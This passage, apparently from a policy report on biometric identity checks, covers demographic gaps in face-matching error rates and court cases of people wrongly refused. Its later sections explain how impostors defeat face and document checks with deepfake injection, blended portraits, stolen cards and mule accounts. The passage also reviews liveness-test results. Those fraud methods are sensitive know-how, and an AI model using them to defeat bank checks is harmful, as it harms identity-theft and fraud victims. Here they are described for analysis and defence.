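| Nigerian women over 65 | 1 in 72 |

With the same algorithm and threshold, the rate for the older Nigerian women is about 220 times the rate for the young Polish men. A bank that looks only at the overall figure would greatly overestimate how well the matcher protects these women.

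The order of the groups varies between tests. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) reports one system whose false match rate (FMR) was highest for Indian faces and lowest for white faces, at 2.5 and 0.3 times the rate of the median group. Black faces were at the median. Women had 2.5 times the FMR of men, and people aged 50 and over had 2.6 times the average. Seven openly available systems had smaller gaps on photographs, with about a threefold difference between the highest and lowest groups. The study covered forensic comparison, and its images differ from those in a bank's app, but it shows that large gaps in false matches still exist in 2026.

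Error rates differ between groups because a matcher's scores can be higher or lower for one group than for another. In an invented example, scores follow bell curves of equal width, and the threshold gives group A an FMR of one in 10,000 and an FNMR of 1%. The software rates group B's faces as more alike, so the group's scores are half a standard deviation higher, both for pairs of strangers and for two pictures of the same person. Group C has poor photographs, so its scores for two pictures of the same person are one standard deviation lower.

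| Group | False match rate | False non-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| B: all scores higher | 6 in 10,000 | 0.2% |
| C: genuine scores lower | 1 in 10,000 | 9% |

Members of group B are the least likely to be rejected and the most exposed to impersonation. Members of group C are as safe from impostors as members of group A but nine times as likely to be rejected. Raising the threshold until group B is as safe as group A was at the original threshold would increase the false non-match rate (FNMR) to 3.4% in group A and about 20% in group C.

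Setting a separate threshold for each group would remove some of this conflict, but a bank would then have to record or guess every applicant's race. The international standard for measuring demographic differences, ISO/IEC 19795-10, recommends applying one threshold to everyone and reporting each group's FMR and FNMR, according to *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026). Researchers who tune a threshold for each group get results that look fairer than a real system would be.

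*Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) notes that the standard doesn't prescribe a single number to sum up fairness. That seems wise, because a combined score could be similar for groups B and C in the example above, even though they have opposite problems.

False matches can also cause rejections when a provider searches its existing customers for duplicate accounts. In Grother's example, the provider has 20,000 people on file from a group with an FMR of one in 100,000, and 80,000 from a group with an FMR of one in ten million. If 1,000 new people from each group apply, the search wrongly links about 200 from the smaller group to someone else's record, but only about eight from the larger. Real gaps can be even wider. With one algorithm in Grother's slides, about one in 16 searches for East Asian women who were not on file produced a false match, compared with one in 1,300 for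 Eastern European men.

### What causes the differences

A neural network trained on few faces from a group may be worse at telling its members apart. NIST lists this as a possible cause of higher false match rates. Grother observed that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which fits this explanation. The link is an inference, because NIST tests commercial algorithms as black boxes. To measure the effect of training data, researchers would have to train the same network on different sets of faces and compare the results.

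NIST attributes some false non-matches to cameras that underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and others to cameras not adjusted for very tall or very short people. Poor light also causes rejections. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* describes a test of nine commercial liveness products with 634 volunteers. On average, the products refused 4% of genuine selfies in office lighting and 14% in low light, where only one product stayed under 3% on every phone. The study's statistical model estimated the effect of lighting but not of skin tone. In a separate test, Homeland Security measured more failures on uncontrolled selfies of people with the darkest skin. Underexposure is a likely explanation, but the test did not isolate its effect.

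The US Department of Homeland Security found that some products failed to extract portraits from identity documents more often for some groups than for others, but it did not establish why. Small, faded or badly lit portraits are an obvious possible cause. Poor images may also increase false matches. BixeLab's *Identity Check Bias Evaluation* (2024), a laboratory test for New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs, found slightly more false acceptances for Māori and Pasifika people. The department reviewed the images and concluded that poor quality was at least part of the reason.

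Rejection rates vary by phone, even among good models. One of the nine liveness products refused 66% of genuine selfies from an iPhone 14 in low light, 38% from a Google Pixel 7 and 4% from a Samsung Galaxy S22. In office light it refused almost none from any of them. Homeland Security also found significant differences between phones in its earlier liveness test, according to Biometric Update. The iPhone, Pixel and Galaxy all came out in 2022, so their results are weak evidence of how a cheap phone with a scratched lens would perform. It is reasonable to expect that such phones cause more rejections among poorer applicants, but GSA has not published the analysis that could have tested this.

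**Ageing.** People look less like their old photographs as they age, and teenagers' faces change fastest. Grother reports that a February 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI, searching a gallery of 1.6 million, failed to find 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose photographs on file had been taken ten years earlier, when they were young teenagers. Accuracy was best for people between 30 and 60, and some other algorithms did much better overall. These failures occurred in a large search, so they don't translate directly into rejection rates for comparing a selfie with a licence, but a 27-year-old with a licence photo from age 17 probably faces a milder version of the same problem. Grother also lists injury as a cause of error.

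**Disability.** The public tests described here give no rejection rates for disabled people, so the evidence comes from individual accounts, which don't establish how often checks exclude them. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of blind people and people with low vision, describes a woman who could not get into her Social Security account because every document photo she uploaded failed the automatic quality check. The system offered no accessible explanation of the error and no other way to proceed. Other users lost their session when they left the page to fetch a code from their email, and had to start again.

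*Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) suggests that facial paralysis, atypical features and difficulty holding a steady pose may make software that estimates age from a face fail more often. They could plausibly affect selfie checks too, since users must also line up their face with a camera, but nobody appears to have measured by how much.

### How small are the gaps in the best systems?

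Industry groups have long argued that good face recognition treats demographic groups almost equally. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the US technology think tank ITIF, pointed out that NIST's 2019 report found "undetectable" differences in false positives for some highly accurate search algorithms, and that most algorithms had lower false negative rates for Black men than for white men. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* stressed that error rates in one-to-one matching were generally below 1%, and often below 0.5%. NIST itself observed that the most equitable search algorithms were also among the most accurate.

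Newer evidence largely supports this argument for rejections at the matching step. When a matcher rejects 0.2% of one group and 0.4% of another, the second group's rate is twice as high, but the difference affects only two people in 1,000. The median results in Homeland Security's earlier round were about that small. A bank that buys a leading matcher and gives it clear pictures can probably keep the gap in wrongful rejections at this step well below one percentage point.

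High accuracy in recognising people does not guarantee equal protection from impostors. Grother asks whether the most accurate algorithm is unbiased, and gives results for a December 2020 algorithm from the Chinese company CloudWalk. Its overall false match rate was three in 100,000, but the rate for the worst pairing of groups was about one in 150.

An accurate matcher also cannot help an applicant whose document or selfie never reaches it. Even Marmot, the best product in the GSA study, refused more than 10% of genuine attempts. When refusals are that common, a modest relative gap between groups would affect many more people than a twofold gap in a leading matcher's false non-match rate (FNMR).

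Small tests can also miss important differences between groups. BixeLab tested New Zealand's system with 148 volunteers, about 58 of them Māori or Pasifika, and the system's liveness detection refused none of them. With no refusals among 58 people, the true refusal rate could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. BixeLab acknowledged that it had fewer than the 245 people needed for its standard accuracy measurement, but considered the sample large enough to compare groups. None of the volunteers had tā moko, the traditional Māori facial tattoo, although the test plan had recommended that Māori with tā moko make up 10–30% of the sample.

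## What has happened to people wrongly refused?

People wrongly refused by identity checks have gone without bank accounts, phone connections, paid work and unemployment benefits. The best-documented cases are a constitutional petition in India and an employment claim in Britain, each of which took more than two years to bring a remedy.

### Pragya Prasun v Union of India

In July 2023 Pragya Prasun, an acid attack survivor, went to a branch of ICICI Bank in India to open an account. Staff insisted that she blink for the camera, which she could not do, according to NDTV's *She Could Not Blink For Bank KYC*. She and other survivors with severe eye burns petitioned the Supreme Court in 2024. The judgment, *Pragya Prasun & Ors. versus Union of India & Ors* (Mahadevan, 2025), records their statement that the same demand had kept them from buying SIM cards.

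The blink was a liveness check, but "digital KYC" under Indian rules takes place face to face. An authorised employee meets the customer, photographs her with the bank's app and compares her with her identity document. The employee could see she was a living person, so the blink test added very little security.

The Reserve Bank of India, the country's banking regulator, replied that its rules had never required blinking. It said staff on a video call, for example, could establish liveness by varying their questions. The telecoms department and the pensions regulator also denied making blinking the only acceptable test, and the securities regulator listed nodding and facial expressions among the alternatives. If they were right, the obstacle came from how firms applied the rules. The Reserve Bank also pointed to an existing rule against denying banking services to disadvantaged people, but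 that rule evidently did not stop a branch from insisting on one particular movement.

The court heard the case together with a petition from Amar Jain, who is blind. Apps gave him too little guidance on lining up his face with the camera, one-time codes expired after 30 seconds, and some checks asked customers to read out text from the screen. The digital KYC rules also allow nobody else in the frame, and Jain asked the court to stop banks from rejecting customers for being prompted. A ban on prompting is presumably meant to catch people who are being coached by a fraudster, but it also catches blind people who need someone to tell them how to hold the phone.

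Both petitions asked for new rules rather than compensation, so the court did not need to decide whether ICICI had treated Prasun unlawfully. The court accepted that the petitioners could not perform visual tasks such as blinking. The Reserve Bank's defence concerned what its rules required, not whether the petitioners could perform these tasks.

On 30 April 2025 the court ruled in their favour. It reasoned that people now need digital systems to reach banking, welfare and other essential services, which makes digital access "an intrinsic component of the right to life and liberty" protected by the constitution (Verdictum, *Supreme Court Issues Directions For Making Process Of Digital KYC Accessible*). The judges also found that the barriers breached India's disability law of 2016, so regulators had to treat accessibility as a legal duty rather than a policy choice.

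The court issued twenty directions, which ABCAUS's *Supreme Court issues directions for digital KYC of persons with disabilities* (2025) sets out in full. The most important for identity checks were:

- The Reserve Bank must issue guidelines on ways to establish liveness other than blinking, and make clear that banks can use video calls that don't require it.
- Firms must accept thumbprints in place of signatures, and paper-based checks must remain available for phone connections.
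- Firms must undergo regular accessibility audits and include blind people when testing new apps.
- A designated officer must be able to override an automated rejection when an accessibility problem caused it.

None of the twenty directions carries a deadline.

### What Indian regulators have done since

The telecoms department had acted before the ruling. It abolished paper-based checks from 1 January 2024, and Prasun complained on 12 February. Five weeks later, on 19 March, the department restored the paper option for disabled customers, who could then get a SIM card without a live photograph. Banking customers waited until August 2025, more than two years after Prasun's visit to the branch.

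On 14 August 2025 the Reserve Bank of India (2025) amended its KYC rules. Liveness checks must not exclude a "person with special needs". Banks must not reject an application "without application of mind", an Indian legal phrase for deciding without considering the case, and the officer must record the reason for any rejection. The amendment mentions only a review of existing instructions, but the law firm Saraf and Partners describes it as a response to the ruling (*RBI notifies amendments to Reserve Bank of India (Know Your Customer (KYC))*).

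The amendment falls short of the court's order in two respects. It bans exclusion but names no alternative to blinking, leaving each bank to find its own. It also requires an officer to consider a rejection and record the reason, but does not expressly allow the officer to overrule the software. An employee whose app will not proceed without a blink could therefore comply by recording "liveness check failed".

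In a separate notice of the same day, *Compliance with Hon’ble Supreme Court Order dated April 30, 2025* (2025), the Reserve Bank of India told banks, payment firms and others to take appropriate measures to comply with the whole judgment. The published copy is now stamped "Withdrawn", probably because the Reserve Bank replaced many older circulars with a consolidated set in late 2025. SCC Online's *RBI’s Comprehensive Framework of 244 Directions* (2025) describes that change. Withdrawing the notice does not cancel the Supreme Court's order, and the Reserve Bank of India's (2025) new rules for commercial banks, issued in November, repeat the provisions on disabled customers and recorded reasons.

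Those November rules also contain a more concrete fallback. If injury, illness or old age prevents an electronic check on someone claiming a government benefit or subsidy, the bank must identify the person another way, such as from a certified copy of an identity document. The bank must log each exception in a central database, with the grounds and the name of the official who approved it. This is much closer to what Prasun needed, but it applies only to people claiming those benefits.

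The securities regulator, SEBI, moved sooner than the Reserve Bank, with a circular on accessible digital KYC in May 2025 that TaxGuru cites.

Indian banks are now also under pressure to prevent fraud. The Supreme Court is considering whether they should bear victims' losses from "digital arrest" fraud, in which criminals pose as police to extort money. A bank that has to pay for fraud has a stronger reason to refuse doubtful applicants, including those whose faces its software handles badly. *Supreme Court seeks bank liability for digital arrest fraud losses* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported in October that the Reserve Bank was expected to issue revised KYC guidelines by 30 November, and that the court wanted to examine the draft first.

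### Pa Edrissa Manjang and Uber Eats

Prasun failed a check as a new customer, whereas Pa Edrissa Manjang was already working as an Uber Eats courier when he failed his checks. He had delivered food in Oxfordshire since November 2019, and the app regularly asked him for a selfie to confirm that he was the person registered to the account. Couriers had to pass this check before they could work. Uber used it as a safety feature and to meet its UK licensing requirements, according to Law360's *Uber Payout Offers Employer Lessons On Mitigating Bias*.

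In 2021 Uber removed him from the platform. His lawyers, Bates Wells, say the company told him it had found "continued mismatches" in his photos. He brought a claim that October for indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation. Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission and his union, the App Drivers and Couriers Union, paid for the case.

Uber asked the employment tribunal to throw out the claim. *Uber Eats settles driver's facial recognition discrimination claim* (Moss, 2024) reports that the judge refused in 2022 and largely confirmed that decision in September 2023. Such a refusal shows only that a claim is arguable. In March 2024, eight months before the final hearing was due, Uber settled for an undisclosed sum. By then it had let Manjang return to work.

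No tribunal therefore decided whether the software was racially biased, as the law firm BCLP's *UK HR Two Minute Monthly April 2024* (2024) points out. Moss's article opens by presenting "ethnically-biased" technology as the cause of the suspension, while the EHRC's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog* more carefully refers to allegations. It is well documented that Manjang lost access to his work, that he had trouble with the checks and that Uber paid to settle. Bias remains an allegation, as does the union's claim that the number of selfies Uber demanded amounted to racial harassment. In BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*, Uber says that its checks include human review and that automated face verification was not why Manjang temporarily lost access.

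Repeated checks make a user more likely to be wrongly rejected at least once than a single check at account opening. Suppose a matcher wrongly rejects 1% of a courier's selfies and the app asks for 100. If the errors are independent, the courier has a 63% chance of at least one false rejection. A sensible operator would not suspend anyone over one mismatch, but might treat several in a row as good evidence that someone else is using the account. Under the same assumption, there is a one-in-a-million chance that three given checks would all wrongly reject this courier.

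That reasoning does not hold for a genuine worker whose registered photo is dark or out of date. If the matcher rejects 20% of such a worker's selfies, any given three checks have a 1 in 125 chance of all failing, and over months of work three failures in a row become likely. "Continued mismatches" may then result from a bad registered photo as easily as from fraud. A human reviewer who looks only at the number of mismatches would make the same mistake as the software. Comparing the photos carefully, or asking the worker to come in and replace the registered one, would be a better way to find the cause.

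### ID.me and US public services

ID.me, a private company, checked the identity of unemployment claimants for more than 20 US states during the COVID-19 pandemic. Claimants photographed an identity document and took a selfie. Those the software could not verify had to queue for a video call with an employee, and many were out of work and waiting for money.

The official findings concern those queues. In November 2022 the House Oversight Committee and the House subcommittee on the coronavirus crisis published data from ID.me showing that average waits for a video call had exceeded four hours in 14 states. They concluded that the company had publicly played down the delays, but did not establish how many people in the queue were genuine claimants. Fraud against pandemic unemployment programmes was extensive, so impostors presumably made the queue longer.

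ID.me's chief executive, Blake Hall, had responded to earlier complaints by blaming users' mistakes, such as selfies that showed only part of the face, rather than face recognition. He may well have been right about many failures, but a claimant who struggles to take an acceptable selfie waits just as long as one whom face recognition wrongly rejects.

A fairly small shortage of staff can create long queues for people the software refuses. If it sends 1,000 people a day to video calls and employees can handle 900, the backlog grows by 100 a day. After a month 3,000 people are waiting, which is more than three days' work even if nobody new joins. An agency that buys a check with a human fallback needs to know the refusal rate before it can work out how many people to hire.

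The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) planned to require ID.me's face check for its online accounts from the summer of 2022, though people could file a tax return without the check. It dropped the requirement in February 2022 after objections from members of Congress and civil liberties groups. New users could instead choose a live video interview with no face recognition. The IRS kept ID.me as its supplier, so people who chose the interview still depended on the company having enough staff to conduct it.

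### How common are such cases?

We can learn little from individual cases about how often checks refuse genuine people, but one case can be enough to prove a design fault. A test that requires blinking, for example, refuses everyone who cannot blink. A larger sample would only help estimate how many people the fault affects. Manjang's checks were not certain to fail, so his case alone could not show whether the software treated Black couriers worse. To find out, a tribunal would have needed the mismatch rates of many couriers, broken down by race and by the quality of their registered photos.

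Counting published cases would not give a frequency either, because very few refusals reach a court. A public body and a union funded Manjang's case, and a senior advocate argued Prasun's petition in the country's highest court. Even a customer with a straightforward grievance may have to be very persistent. In a 2026 petition published by Indian Kanoon, a customer whose bank account was frozen, not necessarily over a failed identity check, says he visited the bank several times, texted the manager, and sent a complaint and a legal notice before he sued. Someone refused a new account can try another bank, and the refusal usually leaves no public record.

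Indian banks must now keep exception databases, which record how often an electronic check could not be completed because of injury, illness or age. The Reserve Bank can inspect them. Publishing the totals alongside the number of people checked would give the first regular count of these failures at Indian banks, though it would leave out customers who gave up before an official approved an exception.

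## How do impostors try to deceive face and document checks?

The checks that wrongly refuse people like Prasun exist because some applicants are impostors. An impostor can use the document of someone they resemble, tamper with a document, show the camera a fake face, or bypass the camera. A criminal can also pay a real person to pass the check, or trick them into doing so. Courts and police have described dozens of accounts opened by deception, but no official statistic shows how often such deception succeeds.

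### What each attack targets

| Attack | What the system wrongly accepts | Check meant to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen document used by a lookalike | The person in the selfie is the person on the card | Face matching |
| Altered or counterfeit document | The issuer produced this card, with this portrait and these details | Document validation and comparison with the issuer's records |
| Presentation attack | A live person is in front of the camera | Liveness detection |
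| Injection attack | The images came from the applicant's camera during this session | Checks on where the images came from, and detection of forged media |
| Document photo blended from two faces | The portrait shows only the person named on the card | Document validation, or the issuing office if the blending came first |
| Real person paid or tricked into passing the check | The person who passed will be the one using the account | Fraud signals and monitoring of the account afterwards |

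A lookalike with a stolen licence should pass both document validation and liveness detection, because the card is genuine and the person is alive. The face matcher is the only remaining check, and Homeland Security's Rally showed that face matchers are weakest against lookalikes.

An impostor can pass the face match by replacing the portrait on a victim's card with his own, because the matcher then compares him with himself and correctly reports a match. Looking up the name and card number may not help, because they belong to a real person. The bank needs to compare the portrait with the one the issuer holds, which it often can't access. Francis Fong of the Hong Kong Information Technology Federation told the South China Morning Post that the city's banks have no way to verify every resident's face, so a fake card and a fake name can pass if they match each other. A passport chip largely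 solves this problem, because the issuer's digital signature covers the portrait as well as the text. A counterfeit may also carry the details of an invented person, known as a synthetic identity.

A subtler alteration is to blend the faces of the cardholder and the impostor into one portrait, which can resemble both closely enough for a matcher to accept either person. Liveness detection doesn't catch this because the impostor takes an ordinary selfie. If someone submits a blended photo when applying for a passport, the resulting passport is genuine, so document validation doesn't catch it either. The passport office has to prevent this, for example by taking the photograph itself.

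### Why a perfect face match cannot stop an injection attack

The verification step that Temoshok and colleagues describe is meant to tie the document to the applicant. A face matcher only checks whether two images show the same person. That helps only if one of the images shows whoever is applying at that moment, and an injection attack breaks this link between image and applicant.

Suppose an attacker has a woman's licence and feeds the system a video of her. The matcher correctly returns a very high score, because both images show the same woman. Its false match rate (FMR) does not cover this attack, since it counts only comparisons between different people. A bank that tightened its threshold from one false match in 10,000 to one in a million would stop many more lookalikes but still accept the video. A more accurate matcher would, if anything, accept it more reliably, because it would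 be better at recognising her.

Liveness detection has a similar weakness if it looks only for signs of a screen, a printed picture or a mask. An injected video may show no such signs, because none of these objects was in front of a camera. A low APCER is no evidence of protection against injection, since it measures only fakes shown to a real camera. A human reviewer who sees only the video and the licence is not much better able to detect the fake, because the faces match.

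The system needs evidence of whether a real camera on the applicant's device took the images during the session. Temoshok and colleagues therefore set requirements for injection and forged media separately from those for biometrics, face comparison by people and physical documents.

### When a real person passes the check for someone else

Some criminals don't need to deceive the face or document check because they use mule accounts, which The Star's *Hong Kong police arrest 139 linked to fraud syndicates, ‘mule accounts’* (2025) describes as bank accounts suspected of being sold or rented out to launder the proceeds of crime. One businesswoman lost HK$33 million in 40 transfers to such accounts. Lo and Ng's *Hong Kong police arrest 1,121* describes an earlier operation against a syndicate that police believed was employing people from mainland China to open accounts in Hong Kong.

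A person hired in this way presents her own document and her own live face. She is not an impostor, so accepting her doesn't count as a false acceptance, and a bank with perfect identity checks could still open accounts for launderers. The fraud mitigation that Temoshok and colleagues list among the aims of identity proofing targets people who use a fraudulent identity, and hers is real. The bank has to notice unusual activity on the account or signs that someone else controls it.

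Someone who has been tricked may not know that the check will open an account. Stating the check's purpose clearly on the screen, or sending a letter to a confirmed address afterwards, could alert them, but neither would deter someone who was being paid.

### The ABN AMRO case

In June 2026 the Amsterdam district court convicted a 34-year-old man who had opened accounts at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO in other people's names, and sentenced him to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended. He opened 47 accounts in 2025, according to Drimble's *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026), which carries a report by the Dutch broadcaster NOS. DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026), which covered the trial in March, gave the number as 46.

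A bank asked applicants to photograph an identity document and take a selfie. Prosecutors said a man had used doctored images of his own face to get past the comparison between the two. Some of the documents came from social media, and others came from people who had answered an advertisement for a flat in Amsterdam and sent a copy of their identity document when asked.

The man denied knowing about the deepfakes. He told the court that he had photographed himself for a job making AI-generated TikTok videos, and that someone else had remotely controlled his computer and produced the images. But several of the pictures and documents were on his phone, and he had transferred money to some of the accounts.

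The fraud came to light because one application paired a woman's document with a man's selfie. *Deepfake Bank Fraud*, an article by Brightside, which sells security training, reports that a human reviewer spotted the mismatch. Software is usually far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, as Grother found, but that advantage applies to genuine photographs. A person can notice that a picture makes no sense even when its similarity score is high.

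Brightside points out that public reporting does not establish whether the man uploaded the altered selfies or injected them. The company still blames weak liveness detection at ABN AMRO. That is a reasonable guess, but the news reports do not describe the bank's liveness checks.

The court ordered the man to pay the bank just over €13,000, or roughly €280 per account, according to Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026). Prosecutors had requested about half that, €6,240. Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers* (2026) reports that criminals used the accounts for bank-helpdesk fraud, among other things. In that fraud, a caller poses as the victim's bank and persuades them to move money. The compensation understates the harm because it covers the bank's claim and not what those victims lost.

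Two years before the verdict, a Dutch MP asked the finance minister about a news story in which hackers copied people's faces to empty their bank accounts. The minister replied in May 2024 that the incident had not occurred in Europe or at a Dutch bank (parliamentary record, *Vragen van het lid De Vree (PVV) aan de Minister van Financiën*, 2024). The ABN AMRO case does not contradict that answer, because the story was about criminals breaking into existing accounts, but it does show that a related fraud reached a large Dutch bank within about a year and continued unnoticed for months.

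### Police cases in Hong Kong

Hong Kong police have described several similar frauds. Their accounts are allegations made at the time of arrest, so they are weaker evidence than a conviction, but unlike the Amsterdam reports, they include the number of failed attempts.

In August 2023 police announced the arrest of six people who had allegedly used eight stolen identity cards to apply for loans and bank accounts. In at least 20 online loan applications, the group used AI-generated images to imitate the cardholders when lenders asked for a live selfie, according to the South China Morning Post. Lenders approved one of the 20, for HK$70,000, according to The Star (2023). The group made 70 other loan applications. The Standard reports that up to 90 applications were made in total and that four succeeded, for a combined HK$200,000.

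If the four loans include the AI-assisted one, the success rate was one in 20 (5%) with AI-generated faces and three in 70 (4%) without them. There were too few successes to tell these rates apart, so the case is little evidence that face-swapping helped the group. The AI images may have been poor, or lenders may have refused most applications for reasons unrelated to identity, such as doubtful proof of income.

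In a case from April 2025, police arrested eight people accused of using at least 21 identity cards, all reported lost, in 44 applications for bank accounts. The group allegedly blended a member's features into the cardholder's picture and then submitted that member's selfie, according to a police account in the AI Incident Database. Brightside says about 30 of the 44 applications succeeded.

The 5% success rate was for loans and the rate of about 68% two years later was for bank accounts, so the two figures don't show that AI-assisted fraud became more successful. A lender has more reasons to turn someone down. The 2023 group also allegedly opened 54 bank accounts with its eight stolen cards, so accounts may already have been easier to obtain than loans.

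In October 2025 police announced 22 further arrests over the use of AI to combine syndicate members' faces with those on identity cards. They alleged that the group had laundered more than HK$190 million, the South China Morning Post reports in *Hong Kong loan scammers using AI to alter identity card photos*. The group used cards reported lost and was active from September 2024 to April 2025, according to TVB News' *Criminal syndicate forge ID cards with AI to open bank accounts* (2025). This case resembles the April one in period and method, so adding their figures together could count some accounts twice.

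The Standard reports that many of those arrested held dummy accounts, so some of the HK$190 million may have passed through accounts that real people had opened in their own names. The figure therefore doesn't measure losses from deceived identity checks, and better forgery detection would have stopped only part of this operation.

### How common are these attacks?

Companies that sell identity checks publish many of the figures on this subject, often as percentage increases. Brightside cites vendor reports that deepfakes make up about one in five biometric fraud attempts and that injection attacks on mobile platforms have risen sharply. It warns that most of these figures come from firms that sell deepfake detection and that their methods are not comparable. This warning is more persuasive because Brightside also profits from concern about fraud.

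A percentage increase means little without the number it starts from. Rises from two attacks to 20 and from 20,000 to 200,000 are both increases of 900%. The figures also cover only the vendor's own customers. If a vendor signs up a cryptocurrency exchange that fraudsters favour, its attack count will rise even if criminals behave as before. A single fraudster who tries 50 times may also add 50 to the total.

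The biggest problem is that vendors can count only the attacks they detect. This invented example shows how misleading the result can be:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | 10 million | 15 million |
| Injection attempts | 500 | 750 |
| Attempts detected | 100 | 600 |
| Attempts missed | 400 | 150 |

The vendor could truthfully report a 500% increase in detected injection attacks, even though one check in 20,000 was an attack in both years and the number of missed attacks fell by more than 60%. Conversely, if attackers improve faster than the software, detected attempts may fall while successful fraud rises.

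Shares have a similar weakness, because the deepfake share of detected attempts can rise even when the number of deepfakes doesn't. If 20 of 100 detected attempts involve deepfakes and the other 80 involve printed photos, the share is 20%. If printed photos fall to 40 the next year and deepfakes stay at 20, the share rises to 33%.

Official fraud totals don't show how many cases involved a deceived identity check. The Politie, the Dutch national police, received almost 70,000 reports of eleven forms of online fraud in 2023, and notes that some forms have grown while others have declined after a peak. Hong Kong police recorded 39,824 frauds in a single year, with losses above HK$9.1 billion, according to Lo and Ng. Victims may not know that an identity check was deceived. Someone who loses money to a caller posing as their bank reports the call, but probably never learns how the criminals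 obtained the account that received the money.

Even a dedicated count would depend on the unit officials chose. They could record the April 2025 case in Hong Kong as eight suspects, 21 stolen identities, 44 attempts or about 30 fraudulent accounts. Only the number of accounts measures successful fraud, and it is the hardest to obtain because a bank records an impostor who passes its checks as a genuine customer until something else exposes the fraud.

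A bank could look for undetected impostors by verifying a random sample of accepted customers again in person. But if impostors are rare, the sample would have to be very large. To show with 95% confidence that impostors hold fewer than one account in 10,000, the bank would need to recheck about 30,000 customers and find no impostors.

The confirmed cases therefore give only a minimum. They show that face and document checks at real banks have let through dozens of fraudulent accounts at a time, but not what share of new customers such accounts represent. Mule accounts may well be the larger problem, since they require no forgery and their holders appear so often among those arrested. However, arrests also reflect who is easiest to trace, and mule account holders have given the bank their real names.

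## How well does spoof detection work?

In tests, the best liveness products stop almost every fake face and refuse few genuine people, but most products do only one of these well. In Homeland Security's 2025 Rally, only two of 18 liveness systems met the minimum standards for both. Software that checks for fake identity cards makes more errors. The main public tests leave out injection attacks.

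### Passive and active liveness detection

Passive liveness detection checks an ordinary selfie or short video for signs of a fake. Active liveness detection also prompts the user to do something, such as blink, and checks the response.

Schuckers (2026) points out in *Challenges in Biometrics* that the international standard on presentation attacks does not define "active". The standard distinguishes between systems that issue no challenge, a voluntary challenge or an involuntary challenge. Blinking on request is a voluntary challenge. In an involuntary challenge, the phone might flash random colours while the software checks how the face responds. This requires no movement from the user, which matters for people like Prasun.

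Homeland Security defined "passive" and "active" differently. In the Rally, passive systems processed images collected beforehand, while active systems ran the whole capture with live volunteers. One company's "active" entry asks for no gestures, according to its announcement, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026). The Rally therefore cannot show whether asking people to blink or turn their heads makes a check more secure.

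### The Rally's liveness track

The track used 645 volunteers and the same three phone models as the matching track. Paravision's *Only Passive System to Meet All DHS RIVR PAD Thresholds* (2026) describes three classes of attack, ranked by effort and cost, from printouts to spoofs that need specialised hardware. The department scored every system on BPCER (the share of genuine attempts refused), APCER (the share of spoof attempts passed) and time, and asked users of the active systems whether they were satisfied.

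Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* counts how many systems reached at least the threshold for each error rate:

| | Active systems (6) | Passive systems (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Refused few enough genuine attempts | 2 | 8 |
| Passed few enough spoofs | 3 | 1 |
| Did both | 1 | 1 |

Of the 12 passive systems, eight met the threshold for accepting genuine users, but only Paravision's met the threshold for detecting spoofs. The six active systems were more secure but harder to get through. Five of them had good satisfaction scores, including some that refused too many people.

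Three companies have published detailed results:

| System | Genuine attempts refused (BPCER) | Spoofs passed (APCER) | Average time | Satisfied users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision (passive) | Below 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.3 seconds | Not measured |
| Idemia (active) | 4.8% | 3.3% | 23 seconds | 93% |
| Identy.io (active) | 6% | 0% | 18 seconds | 96.3% |

Identy.io's system was the only one of the 18 to stop every attack, but it refused 6% of genuine users on iPhones, missing the 5% threshold. On Android phones it refused 3.4%, which would have met the threshold. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) correctly advertises its system as the only active one to meet every threshold, though it did so narrowly, refusing 4.8% of genuine users.

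The passive and active tests measured different things, so Paravision's system may not be the clear winner it appears to be. Paravision's claim to be about ten times faster compares the 2.3 seconds its software takes to process a picture with the 23 seconds a person takes to complete Idemia's check. Paravision's refusal rate also leaves out anyone who would have struggled to take a usable selfie alone, because the software was tested on existing pictures.

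Like the error rates in the matching track, the spoof figures are worst cases. Incode, whose passive system came second to Paravision's on this measure, explains that the published APCER covers only the type of attack that a system handled worst. Incode has an interest in making this point, since Paravision puts the second-best passive APCER at nearly 14%, eight times its own. But the worst case is the right figure for a bank, because a persistent attacker can try several methods and keep using whichever works.

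Worst-case figures also rest on few attempts. Paravision's 1.7% and Idemia's 3.3% match one and two successful spoofs in 60 attempts. If each type of attack was tried about 60 times, which is a guess from the percentages, the two companies differ by a single spoof, and their true rates could easily be in the opposite order. Even a system that stopped all 60 could have a true APCER of nearly 5% for that type of attack, at 95% confidence.

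A spoof must also pass the face matcher, but that check may not help much, because a mask or picture of the victim is meant to look like the victim.

### Are older users refused more often?

Paravision says some active systems in the Rally made more errors with older users. It gives no figures, but the department's earlier round of tests makes the claim plausible. That round tested six active systems, each on an iPhone and an Android phone. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reports that the software refused significantly more older users in ten of the 12 combinations. Biometric Update's overview of the round puts the error rate of active systems at 9% for people aged 18 to 45 and 20% for people aged 46 and over.

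A group that starts at 46 includes many people who have used smartphones for most of their adult lives. If difficulty with the instructions causes the errors, people in their seventies and eighties probably have an error rate above 20%. The test did not establish the cause, but only one or two of the 15 passive systems showed a significant gap for any given demographic group, which suggests that the errors come more from the interaction than from how the software processes older faces.

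### Low light and automatic capture

Most liveness tests use good pictures. John Howard and colleagues studied the effect of worse ones in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, the study of nine passive products described earlier. They collected the selfies in September 2024 and compared three situations.

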